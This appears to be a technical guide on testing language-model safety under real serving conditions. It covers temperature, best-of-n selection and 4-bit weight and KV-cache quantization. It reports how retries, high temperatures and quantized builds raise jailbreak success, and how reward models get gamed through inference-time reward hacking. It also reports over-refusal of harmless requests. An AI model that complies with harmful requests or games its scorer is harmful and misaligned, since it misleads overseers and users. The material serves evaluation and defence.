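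Their method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then 4.6% for 10,000 queries and 13% for 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

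The same trend gives a forecast of aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful reply when every query gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if every individual probability is low.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and tested them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts are too imprecise to certify a specific rate, but a deployer can use them to recognize when failures absent from a small test are likely to appear at scale.

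Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same thing. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

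The forecasts, like the statistical bounds described earlier, hold only while the source of queries and the policy stay the same. They may therefore no longer hold if attackers adapt their prompts or the sampling temperature changes.

### Why studies of temperature disagree

Several studies find that safety falls as temperature rises. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) tested models that reason before answering. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of prompts for which all five replies were safe fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p and top-k made little difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) also found that temperature was the most influential setting, and attack success on one set of jailbreaks rose sharply at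 temperatures above 0.8.

Other studies find little or no effect. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) compared greedy decoding with T = 0.7 on a subset of its models and found no significant difference in refusals. *LISAA* (2024) found no significant overall effect of temperature on ten models' awareness of information security, which is a different skill from refusing. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at T = 0.7 than at T = 0, although the ranges across training seeds overlapped. Their Mistral models showed no discernible effect.

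Part of the disagreement comes from the range of temperatures tested. Howard and colleagues took the JailbreakBench prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused under greedy decoding and sampled its responses at higher temperatures. The model still refused 99.7% of the time at T = 1, 98.6% at T = 1.5, and 92.0% at T = 2. The effect is so small at T = 1 that a comparison of T = 0 with T = 0.7 would probably miss it.

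The measured effect of temperature also depends on how safety is scored. The SORRY-Bench comparison averaged over single replies, and that average can stay the same while results for individual prompts change. The figure from Jiang and colleagues counts a prompt as safe only if all five replies are safe, so it falls whenever replies become more varied. The two measures differ widely even at a fixed temperature. On 60 harmful prompts at T = 1, 72.7% of Kimi-k1.5's individual replies were safe, but all five were safe for only 41.7% of prompts.

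Different definitions of harm may explain some of the remaining difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues count any failure to refuse as a successful attack, so garbled text at high temperatures could raise their attack success rate, whereas it may have lowered the rate in Larsen's study.

The evidence suggests that raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to about 0.7 changes the average refusal rate only slightly for many ordinary chat models. It is less reassuring about reasoning models, temperatures well above 1, and users who can retry.

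### Keep the greedy refusals at high temperature

Some applications, such as story writing, need a high temperature for variety. Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues propose, tries to keep the model's greedy refusals in such systems. It works as follows:

1. The server starts a greedy reply and compares its opening with a list of known refusal phrases.
2. If the opening keeps matching, the server finishes the greedy refusal and returns it.
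3. If the opening stops matching, the server discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature.

Refusals are so uniform that a few tokens usually settle whether the model refuses. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with the same four words.

The researchers tested seven models on 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. With ordinary sampling at T = 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, and the method raised this to 98.3%. The benefit is larger for users who retry. Depending on the model, 14.5–38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten ordinary samples, compared with 1.5–11.9% under the method. For prompts that the models did not refuse, the method increased median response time by only 2.2–4.3%.

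The method has clear limits:

- It does nothing for a harmful prompt that the model answers under greedy decoding. An attacker only has to find wording that gets past the greedy refusal.
- It also preserves every mistaken refusal of a harmless request.
- It can miss refusals with unusual wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the server failed to recognize 20.3% of greedy refusals and sampled new replies. Most of those were refusals as well, so the final loss was 4.3%.
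- The experiments stopped replies at 128 tokens and turned reasoning off, so they say little about long answers or reasoning models.

The result is also a new policy that is greedy on some prompts and samples on others. A deployer who adopts it needs to test the whole system, because neither a greedy test nor an ordinary high-temperature test covers it.

### A procedure for testing

1. Record the temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and any repetition penalties that the server actually applies, and the order in which it applies them. Note which of these settings users can change.
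2. Test at the served settings and at the extremes that users can reach. If an API accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, both ends need a test, along with the loosest cutoffs. A greedy run is still useful for comparison with published results.
3. Sample several replies per prompt. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that the observed jailbreak rate rises with the number of replies, with diminishing returns. Ten replies are a reasonable start, but ten harmless replies still leave room for a harm rate of up to 26% on that prompt at 95% confidence. High-stakes prompts need many more, or importance sampling.
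4. Run the judge at temperature zero, and label incoherent replies separately.
5. Report the mean harm rate, which describes a typical single reply, and the any-of-k rate, which is the share of prompts that get at least one harmful reply in k tries. Choose k to match the number of retries that the service allows or that a determined user would make.

The any-of-k rate can't be calculated from the mean. With a mean harm rate of 1%, 63% of prompts will get a harmful reply within 100 tries if every prompt has that same rate, but only 1% will if the model always complies with 1% of prompts and never with the others.

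For a prompt with c harmful replies among n samples, the evaluator can estimate the any-of-k rate as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k replies that include a harmful one. With one harmful reply in 20 samples, the any-of-10 rate is 50%. Averaging over prompts gives the rate for the benchmark.

This formula works only when k is no larger than n. For larger k, *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method that models attack success under repeated sampling by fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1). It can predict an any-of-1,000 rate from 100 samples. The prediction depends on the curve's shape near zero, where 100 samples give little information, so a deployer should check it by sampling directly on a few prompts.

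## Check best-of-n selection

The chance of at least one harmful reply in several tries also matters when the server retries automatically, as in best-of-n selection. The user sees only the candidate that the scorer (usually a reward model) ranks highest, so selection can make harmful replies rarer or more common, depending on how the scorer rates them.

### How far selection can move the harm rate

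Let p be the probability that the base policy, which produces the candidates, gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. The selected reply can be harmful only if at least one candidate is harmful, and it must be harmful if all of them are. With independent candidates, this gives

p^n ≤ harm rate after selection ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

With p = 1% and n = 16, the range is 10^−32 to 14.9%. The derivation assumes nothing about the scorer, so the range holds for every rule that returns one of the n candidates. The np limit also follows from the fact that best-of-n makes no reply more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this fact in their proofs in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

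A test of the base policy therefore guarantees much less after selection. If 300 sampled replies contain no harm, the base rate is below about 1%, but the rate under best-of-16 could still be almost 15%. To guarantee a rate below 1% with any scorer, the evaluator would need a base rate below 0.063%, which takes about 4,800 harmless replies in a row. Testing the selected system directly takes 300 final replies. The server still generates 4,800 candidates, but the judge labels only 300.

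The same range holds for averages over many prompts, though it is often wider than necessary. If a model always complies with 1% of prompts and never with the rest, the candidates for each prompt either all comply or all refuse, so selection leaves the rate at 1%. Selection matters most for prompts on which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. It also has no effect unless the candidates differ. Under greedy decoding all n would be the same apart from rounding, so a greedy test reveals little about a system that samples and selects.

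### Three kinds of scorer

The table shows the harm rate after selection for three idealized scorers when p is 1%.

| Scorer | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to harm | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ranks harmful replies first | 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| Ranks harmful replies last | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A scorer is indifferent if harmful and harmless replies to the prompt have the same distribution of scores. A scorer trained only on helpfulness could come closer to the second row, because detailed instructions answer a harmful request better than a refusal does. The third row requires at least one harmless candidate. If an attack raises p to 95%, all 16 candidates are harmful 44% of the time, and in those cases even a perfect safety scorer can't help unless the system can return nothing.

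Real systems often combine a safety filter with a helpfulness scorer, and their errors can compound. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses are harmful, the filter removes 90% of those, and the scorer ranks any that remain first. Each candidate then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and passing the filter, but with n = 16 the user receives a harmful response 1.6% of the time, which is more often than with no filter and no selection.

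Over-refusal follows the same formula. If the base policy wrongly refuses a harmless request 5% of the time and the scorer always prefers refusals, best-of-16 refuses it 56% of the time. Some scorers do have this preference. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) evaluates six small reward models trained for harmlessness, using the over-refusal benchmark XSTest. The models preferred the correct reply for at least 97% of the prompts that call for a refusal, but for at most 8.3% of those that call for an answer.

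### Why a small KL divergence does not settle safety

Developers often describe best-of-n as a mild change because its KL divergence from the base policy grows slowly with n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the standard limit, which comes from earlier work:

KL(selected ‖ base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be a reply's percentile in the scorer's ranking, from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, u is uniform under the base policy. The winner's percentile has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, or ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u]. Under the winner's density, E[ln u] equals −1/n, which gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. The limit is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 4.55 nats at n = 256.

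The formula depends on n but not on the scorer. Two scorers can therefore move the policy equally far in KL divergence even if one ranks harmful replies first, giving a harm rate of 14.9%, and the other ranks them last, giving a rate of almost zero.

The limit is also too loose to rule out harm by itself. If the harm rate starts at 1%, a divergence of 1.84 nats is compatible with any rate up to about 55%, and Pinsker's inequality gives an even looser bound. Even a divergence of 0.27 nats is enough for the rate to rise about fifteenfold, from 1% to 14.9%.

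### When better scores mean worse replies

A scorer only estimates quality, so choosing the highest-scoring of n responses favors those it overrates. The winner's average percentile by score is n/(n + 1), which is the 94th for n = 16 and the 99.6th for n = 256. As n grows, the winner is more likely to have been chosen because of a scoring error. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

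In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define inference-time reward hacking as the point past which true quality falls while the scorer's reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They distinguish it from three other patterns, in which quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises.

The paper's main theorem is that quality has at most one turning point as n grows. The paper states this for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, suppose replies are good only if they fall between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the scorer's ranking or above the 99.99th. The chance of selecting a good reply is 9% at n = 1, 71% at n = 25 and about 6% at n = 500, and then it climbs toward 100%, so quality turns twice. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most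 once as the score rises. A deployer usually can't verify that condition for harmful replies, so a deployer who has found one peak still needs to test the value of n in use.

In one of their experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers used an established reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained much smaller scorers to imitate its preferences, in some runs with 25% label noise. With some of these scorers, the true quality of the selected reply rose and then fell as n increased. When higher scores corresponded to lower true quality throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

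Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain when the decline starts. They bound the gap in expected quality between best-of-n and a good comparison policy by two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are

C / n + ε √n

C measures how rarely the base policy produces the comparison policy's replies, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary replies from the base policy. As n grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good reply, while the second grows because the pool is more likely to contain a bad reply that the scorer overrates. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.04 at n = 16 and 0.16 at n = 256. A better scorer therefore allows a larger n before quality declines.

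This is a worst-case limit, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with √n. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, as the theory predicts.

A low average scorer error offers little protection against rare harm. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) construct a case in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* with two possible replies, one of them harmful and rare. If the harmful reply has a probability of 0.1% and the scorer overrates it by 0.1, the scorer's root-mean-square error is only 0.003. But the system returns that reply whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens 95% of the time at n = 3,000.

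### Softer selection rules

Several methods limit reward hacking by making selection depend less strongly on the score. In soft best-of-n, the server picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, which is the same as sampling from the base policy, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If one of 16 candidates is harmful and scores one point above the other 15, which are tied, ordinary best-of-n always returns the harmful one. Soft best-of-n returns it 57% of the time at λ = 3 and 15% at λ = 1. Aminian and colleagues find that this smoothing helps most when the scorer is poor.

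Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random for each request. Their HedgeTune procedure finds the setting with the highest true quality for any of these rules. It needs a set of replies with both the scorer's ratings and a trusted measure of quality. If that measure leaves out harm, HedgeTune can choose a setting that increases harm.

Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which gives each reply a weight that rises linearly with its score and is zero below a cutoff. A parameter β controls how cautious the rule is. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method that samples n candidates and returns a random one from the n/M highest-scoring, where M is fixed. With n = 256 and M = 16, the server picks at random from the top 16.

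For safety, the most useful difference between these rules is the highest harm rate each allows. In the table, μ is the Poisson parameter (the average number of candidates is μ + 1) and R is the range of the scores.

| Rule | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, soft or ordinary | 1 − (1 − p)^n |
| Best-of-Poisson | 1 − (1 − p) × exp(−μp) |
| Inference-time pessimism (ideal form) | (1 + R/β) × p, for any n |
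| Random choice from the top n/M | M × p, for any n |

With the last two rules, an operator can increase n without raising the limit. Neither rule lowers the harm rate by itself, and both depend on how the scorer ranks harmful replies.

Sriraman and Block also defend ordinary best-of-n. They argue that expected reward is an artificial target because developers usually train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons. They instead measure the win rate, which is how often the selected reply beats one from the base policy, counting ties as half. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best win rate that any method could guarantee by sampling and scoring. The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues can do much worse by win rate. Sriraman and Block agree, though, that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is too large.

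Their defense is convincing for ordinary quality but has little bearing on rare harm. In a win rate, a dangerous reply counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull one. If 1% of replies are harmful, they can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point.

The analysis in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) favors aggressive selection for prompts where few candidates score near the maximum, and cautious selection where many do. The method estimates which case applies to each prompt and adjusts the selection rule to match. A server using it would select more aggressively for some requests than for others, and a safety test would have to cover that variation.

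### What direct tests have found

Direct measurements of harm under best-of-n are hard to find. The most informative is an experiment by Wachi and colleagues, who sampled 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful prompts, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. They removed the replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe, then selected the remaining reply that the reward model Beaver scored highest. A separate classifier then classified the selected reply as harmful or not.

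With one candidate, 9.1% of the replies that passed the filter were harmful. With 256 candidates, the figure was 13.4% when the Beaver reward model ranked them and 6.8% when another reward model, Skywork, did. The candidates, the filter and the judge's labels were the same in both cases, so the ranking alone explains the difference.

Wachi and colleagues also separated two causes of harm. At n = 256, in 1.6% of cases, all the candidates that passed the filter were harmful, with either reward model. A harmful candidate outscored a harmless one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The pattern was the same with a second safety filter, but the overall increase in harm was smaller.

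These changes are far smaller than the theoretical range allows. One likely reason is that harm rates vary by prompt, so many prompts offer little choice between harmful and harmless candidates. Another is that neither reward model consistently ranked harmful replies first or last. The experiment covers one base model, and the rates exclude cases in which no candidate passed the filter.

The researchers also tested a cautious rule similar to that of Huang and colleagues. With Beaver, the rule stayed closer to the starting rate than ordinary selection did. But with Skywork, it produced more harm than ordinary selection (8.7% against 6.8%) because it made less use of a ranking that favored harmless replies.

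Best-of-n selection with a safety scorer can reduce harm substantially. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it with a safety classifier as the scorer and replies of at most 32 tokens. Attack success fell from 66.0% to 28.5% on one benchmark and from 89.7% to 58.2% on another. The reduced rates are still high, and such short replies give little evidence about harm that appears later in an answer.

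Average quality can improve even as some failures become more common. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested best-of-n for quality rather than safety, using 1,000 prompts from a set of film reviews. Raising n from 1 to 32 improved average quality, but the number of unacceptable replies that the scorer rated as good rose from 104 to 210.

None of these experiments measures harm when replies are selected only for helpfulness, with no safety filter. The expectation that harm rises with n in such a system is therefore theoretical, though the result with Beaver makes it plausible. Users can also select replies themselves by asking again until they get one they like.

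### Models trained for selection

Some developers account for the selection rule during training, an approach called inference-aware alignment. The InfAlign framework by Balashankar and colleagues transforms the reward so that the trained policy performs well after selection rather than on a single sample.

Training a model for best-of-n selection can make the safety of its single replies a poor guide to the safety of its selected replies, and the reverse. Suppose a developer trains a model for best-of-16 with a scorer that always rejects harmful replies. Even if half of the model's replies were harmful, all 16 candidates would be harmful only 0.0015% of the time, so training would do little to make single replies safer. If the operator later turned selection off to save money, half of the replies would be harmful. No published result shows a failure this extreme, but the training objective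 gives little incentive to prevent one. A model trained this way needs a new safety test whenever n or the scorer changes, including when selection is turned off (n = 1).

Other developers train the selected behavior into the weights, so that a single sample resembles the best of many. Hsu and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One fine-tunes the model on replies that best-of-n selected, and another minimizes the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the best-of-n distribution. Aminian and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n outputs to fine-tune Llama 2.

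The resulting model takes less compute to run, but the limits above no longer strictly apply, because it isn't choosing from n samples of the original policy. If the training were perfect and the scorer stayed the same, two rounds of training on best-of-16 replies would equal one round on best-of-256 replies, and for a base harm rate of 1%, the upper limit would rise from 14.9% to 92.4%. The same happens when an operator applies best-of-16 to a model that already learned from best-of-16 replies, so a deployer should ask whether training included selection.

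### What to record and how to test

The record of a best-of-n system should include:

- The number of candidates, and whether it varies with the request, the load on the server or the customer's plan.
- The sampling settings for the candidates, since these determine p and how much the candidates differ.
- The exact version of the scorer and of any filter, with its threshold. Updating the scorer changes the policy even if the language model stays the same.
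- The selection rule and its parameters, such as λ, β or M.
- How the system breaks ties. A safety classifier may give most candidates nearly the same score. If the server then returns the first one, the system behaves much like the base policy, but if it returns the longest, it may favor detailed harmful answers.
- How the system treats refusals. The scorer may rate them like any other reply, or the server may discard them before scoring. If it discards them, one compliant candidate among 16 is enough for the user to receive a harmful reply.
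- What the user receives when no candidate passes the filter. A fixed refusal is safe, whereas returning the least bad candidate is not.

An evaluator can estimate the harm rate for many values of n from one pool of replies. For each prompt, the evaluator samples N replies, ranks them from the lowest score to the highest with the deployed scorer, and has a judge label them. Of all possible sets of n replies, the share in which the reply at rank i wins is

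C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The estimated harm rate is the sum of these shares over the harmful replies. With N = 100 and n = 16, the top reply is selected in 16% of sets and the second in 13.6%, so the labels of a few high-scoring replies largely determine the result. The pool should be several times larger than n. The formula assumes no ties. A final check on the live system is necessary to catch differences in tie-breaking or refusal handling.

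The judge must be a different model from the scorer and the filter. In the earlier example, the filter missed a tenth of harmful candidates, and the system returned one of them 1.6% of the time. If that filter were also the judge, it would miss the same candidates again, and the measured harm rate would be zero.

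## Check the quantized build

Unlike best-of-n selection, quantization changes the model's weights. People who quantize a model usually check that the copy is still capable, but they need a separate test of whether it still refuses the same requests.

### Rounding to 4 bits

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The software therefore splits each weight matrix into small groups, often of 64 weights, and gives each group its own 16 values, evenly spaced from the group's lowest weight to its highest. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of these values.

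Take a group of six weights that runs from −0.30 to 0.45. The range is 0.75, so the 16 values lie 0.05 apart.

| Original | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Error | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |

No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.025 here. But a single large weight increases the errors for its whole group. If the last weight were 2.70, the step would be 0.20, and 0.02 and 0.07 would both round to 0.10.

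The file also stores a scale and a starting point for each group, typically in 16 bits each. It therefore uses 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 weights and 5 bits with groups of 32. In two models that Kaya measured, rounding in groups of 64 changed a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its overall size.

### How the methods choose values

The procedure above is round-to-nearest, which uses only the weights. AWQ also runs the model on calibration text to find which inputs to each layer are large, because an error in a weight matters more when the weight multiplies a large input. It multiplies the weights for those inputs by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor. If 0.07 in the example is such a weight and the factor is 2, AWQ doubles it to 0.14 and rounds that to 0.15. This acts like a weight of 0.075, because the input is halved, so the error shrinks from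 0.02 to 0.005.

GPTQ, which also uses calibration text, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors so far. After rounding 0.07 down to 0.05, it might raise the next weight from 0.21 to 0.23, which rounds to 0.25. If the two weights usually receive similar inputs, the output depends mainly on their sum, which was originally 0.28. GPTQ makes the sum 0.30, which is closer than the 0.25 that plain rounding would give.

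GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, supports many quantization schemes. The popular Q4_K_M scheme stores most weights in 4 bits and some of the more sensitive matrices in 6. It divides weights into small groups within larger blocks and compresses the groups' scales as well. Kaya's Q4_K_M files averaged 5 bits per weight.

These methods make errors of similar size but in very different patterns. Kaya compared the patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity to round-to-nearest's error pattern was about 0.3 for GPTQ and 0.1 for MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

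### An audit of 51 builds

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (June 2026), Kadadekar examined whether good quality scores can justify skipping a safety test. The audit covers 51 versions of six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, made up of the baselines, GGUF builds at several sizes, 5 AWQ builds and 6 GPTQ builds. Kadadekar classed a build as a hidden danger if its quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds qualified, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

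| Model | Build | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

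The audit also measured refusal with a judge model. By that measure, the largest change was 56.8 points among the AWQ builds, 51.4 among the GPTQ builds and 2.7 among the Q4_K_M builds. No Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S row in the table would fall below the 10-point threshold. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, so one judge's errors are unlikely to explain the largest falls.

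Rounding may not be the only cause, though. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds on different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so some of the difference between methods could come from the software. A quality gain of more than 8 points would also be a strange result of rounding, so something else, such as the prompt format, may have changed for Llama-3.2-1B.

The Q4_K_M result is encouraging but isn't enough to certify the format. Each build received at most 468 safety prompts, only some of which tested refusal. These are too few to establish equivalence within 3 points at ordinary levels of churn. Kadadekar's deployment protocol, which combines several safety measures, also rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds.

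### Three models and an 8-bit control

In November 2026, Kaya tested whether 4-bit rounding affects a model's safety more than a harmless disturbance would. The study used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, all with greedy decoding. The control was an 8-bit copy of each model, which has 256 values per group instead of 16, so its steps are 17 times finer.

The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7–35% of their replies matched the original's word for word, depending on the model. The judge's label changed for 3.0–10.1% of prompts. Harm rates shifted by at most 1.2 points, and every confidence interval for the shift included zero.

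Kaya then tested the 4-bit copies in two settings. In the first, also used in the earlier paired comparison, the model continued a reply that had already begun to comply. In the second, the model answered 400 held-out jailbreak prompts from the beginning. The table shows the change in compliance for each setting, in percentage points. The last column shows the change in refusals of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

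| Model | Reply already begun | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

The clearest result is for Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.2 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). A second judge also found a drop at 4 bits, of 7.2 points. Kaya had predicted the direction of this change from a separate set of 200 prompts. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change.

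This drop seems to reflect a general reluctance to answer requests that look like jailbreaks, rather than better recognition of harm. The 4-bit copy also refused 15.2% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, up from 9.5%. The odds of compliance fell by about 35% for the harmful prompts and 41% for these harmless ones. Its refusal rate barely changed on plainly worded safe requests. The result for harmless jailbreak-style requests is less certain than the main one, because Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance and it rests on 210 prompts.

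On plain harmful requests where Qwen2.5-3B began its own replies, compliance rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from 1.6% to 4.3%, but that more than doubled the rate of harmful replies.

Kaya repeated the tests on other builds of the two models that had shifted. The table gives the change in compliance for Qwen2.5-3B when its reply had already been started for it, and for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts.

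| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in only one of the two models, and MXFP4 reproduced it only in the other. The extra half bit does not explain why Q4_K_M left Qwen2.5-3B's rate unchanged, because round-to-nearest in groups of 32 also uses 5 bits and shifted that rate by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M still changed the labels of 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, but the changes had no significant net direction.

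### The pattern of the error sets the direction

One explanation for these shifts is that any disturbance of this size would push a given model the same way, for example because its refusals are fragile. Another is that the direction depends on the specific rounding error. Kaya separated the two by adding artificial errors to the full-precision weights. In the earlier example, rounding turns 0.07 into 0.05, an error of −0.02. The artificial versions work as follows:

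- The mirrored error has the opposite sign, so 0.07 becomes 0.09.
- The shuffled error gives each weight the error of another weight in its group. The sizes stay the same but land in different places.
- The Gaussian error is random noise of the same overall size.
- The scaled error is half or twice the real one, so 0.07 becomes 0.06 or 0.03.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
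|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or Gaussian, mean of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| The real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

(The real-error row differs slightly from the earlier tables because Kaya added the error to a full-precision copy instead of running the 4-bit file.)

The mirrored error shifted the harm rate in the opposite direction from the real error, and the shifts from random errors averaged close to zero. If the models reacted the same way to any disturbance of this size, all of these errors should have shifted the rate in the same direction. The results are expected if the harm rate changes roughly in proportion to the error. Reversing the error then reverses the shift, doubling it roughly doubles the shift, and random errors are as likely to raise the rate as to lower it.

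The mirrored test also shows how much of each shift depends on the sign of the error. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results is the part that reverses with the sign, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. Calculated from the 4-bit files' own shifts, the part that reverses is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. The part that doesn't reverse is +1.6 for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama, so up to a third of Llama's shift may be a general reaction to disturbance.

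The evidence is good but not conclusive. Neither mirrored result is significant alone, although each differs clearly from the real one. Each model was also tested with only six random errors, whose effects on Llama-3.2-3B ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The three shuffled errors averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. In practice, this range means that an arbitrary error of ordinary size can move a model's compliance by several points in either direction.

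### Quantizing the attention cache

A server can also quantize numbers that it computes while the model runs. At every layer, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this KV cache can take more memory than anything else, so many servers quantize it. Doing so doesn't change the model file, so a deployer who checks only the file will miss it.

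Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on five benchmarks with 1,894 prompts in total. With a 4-bit cache, 90.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's full-precision refusals turned into compliance, compared with 15.2% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits but about 92% at 2 bits.

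The measure counts only lost refusals, so it would be positive even if labels changed in both directions. This effect can't explain the large losses, though. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache, which suggests that the background level is low.

The number of bits alone does not identify a cache format either. In vLLM, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another. The worse format uses more of its 8 bits for the range of numbers it can represent and fewer for precision.

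Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the same problem as with the 2.70 weight in the earlier example. If a few channels of the cache hold very large numbers and all channels share one scale, the steps become too coarse for the other channels. A model whose refusals depend on those smaller channels stops refusing. Separate scales should help in that case, but they help less if refusals depend on the large channels.

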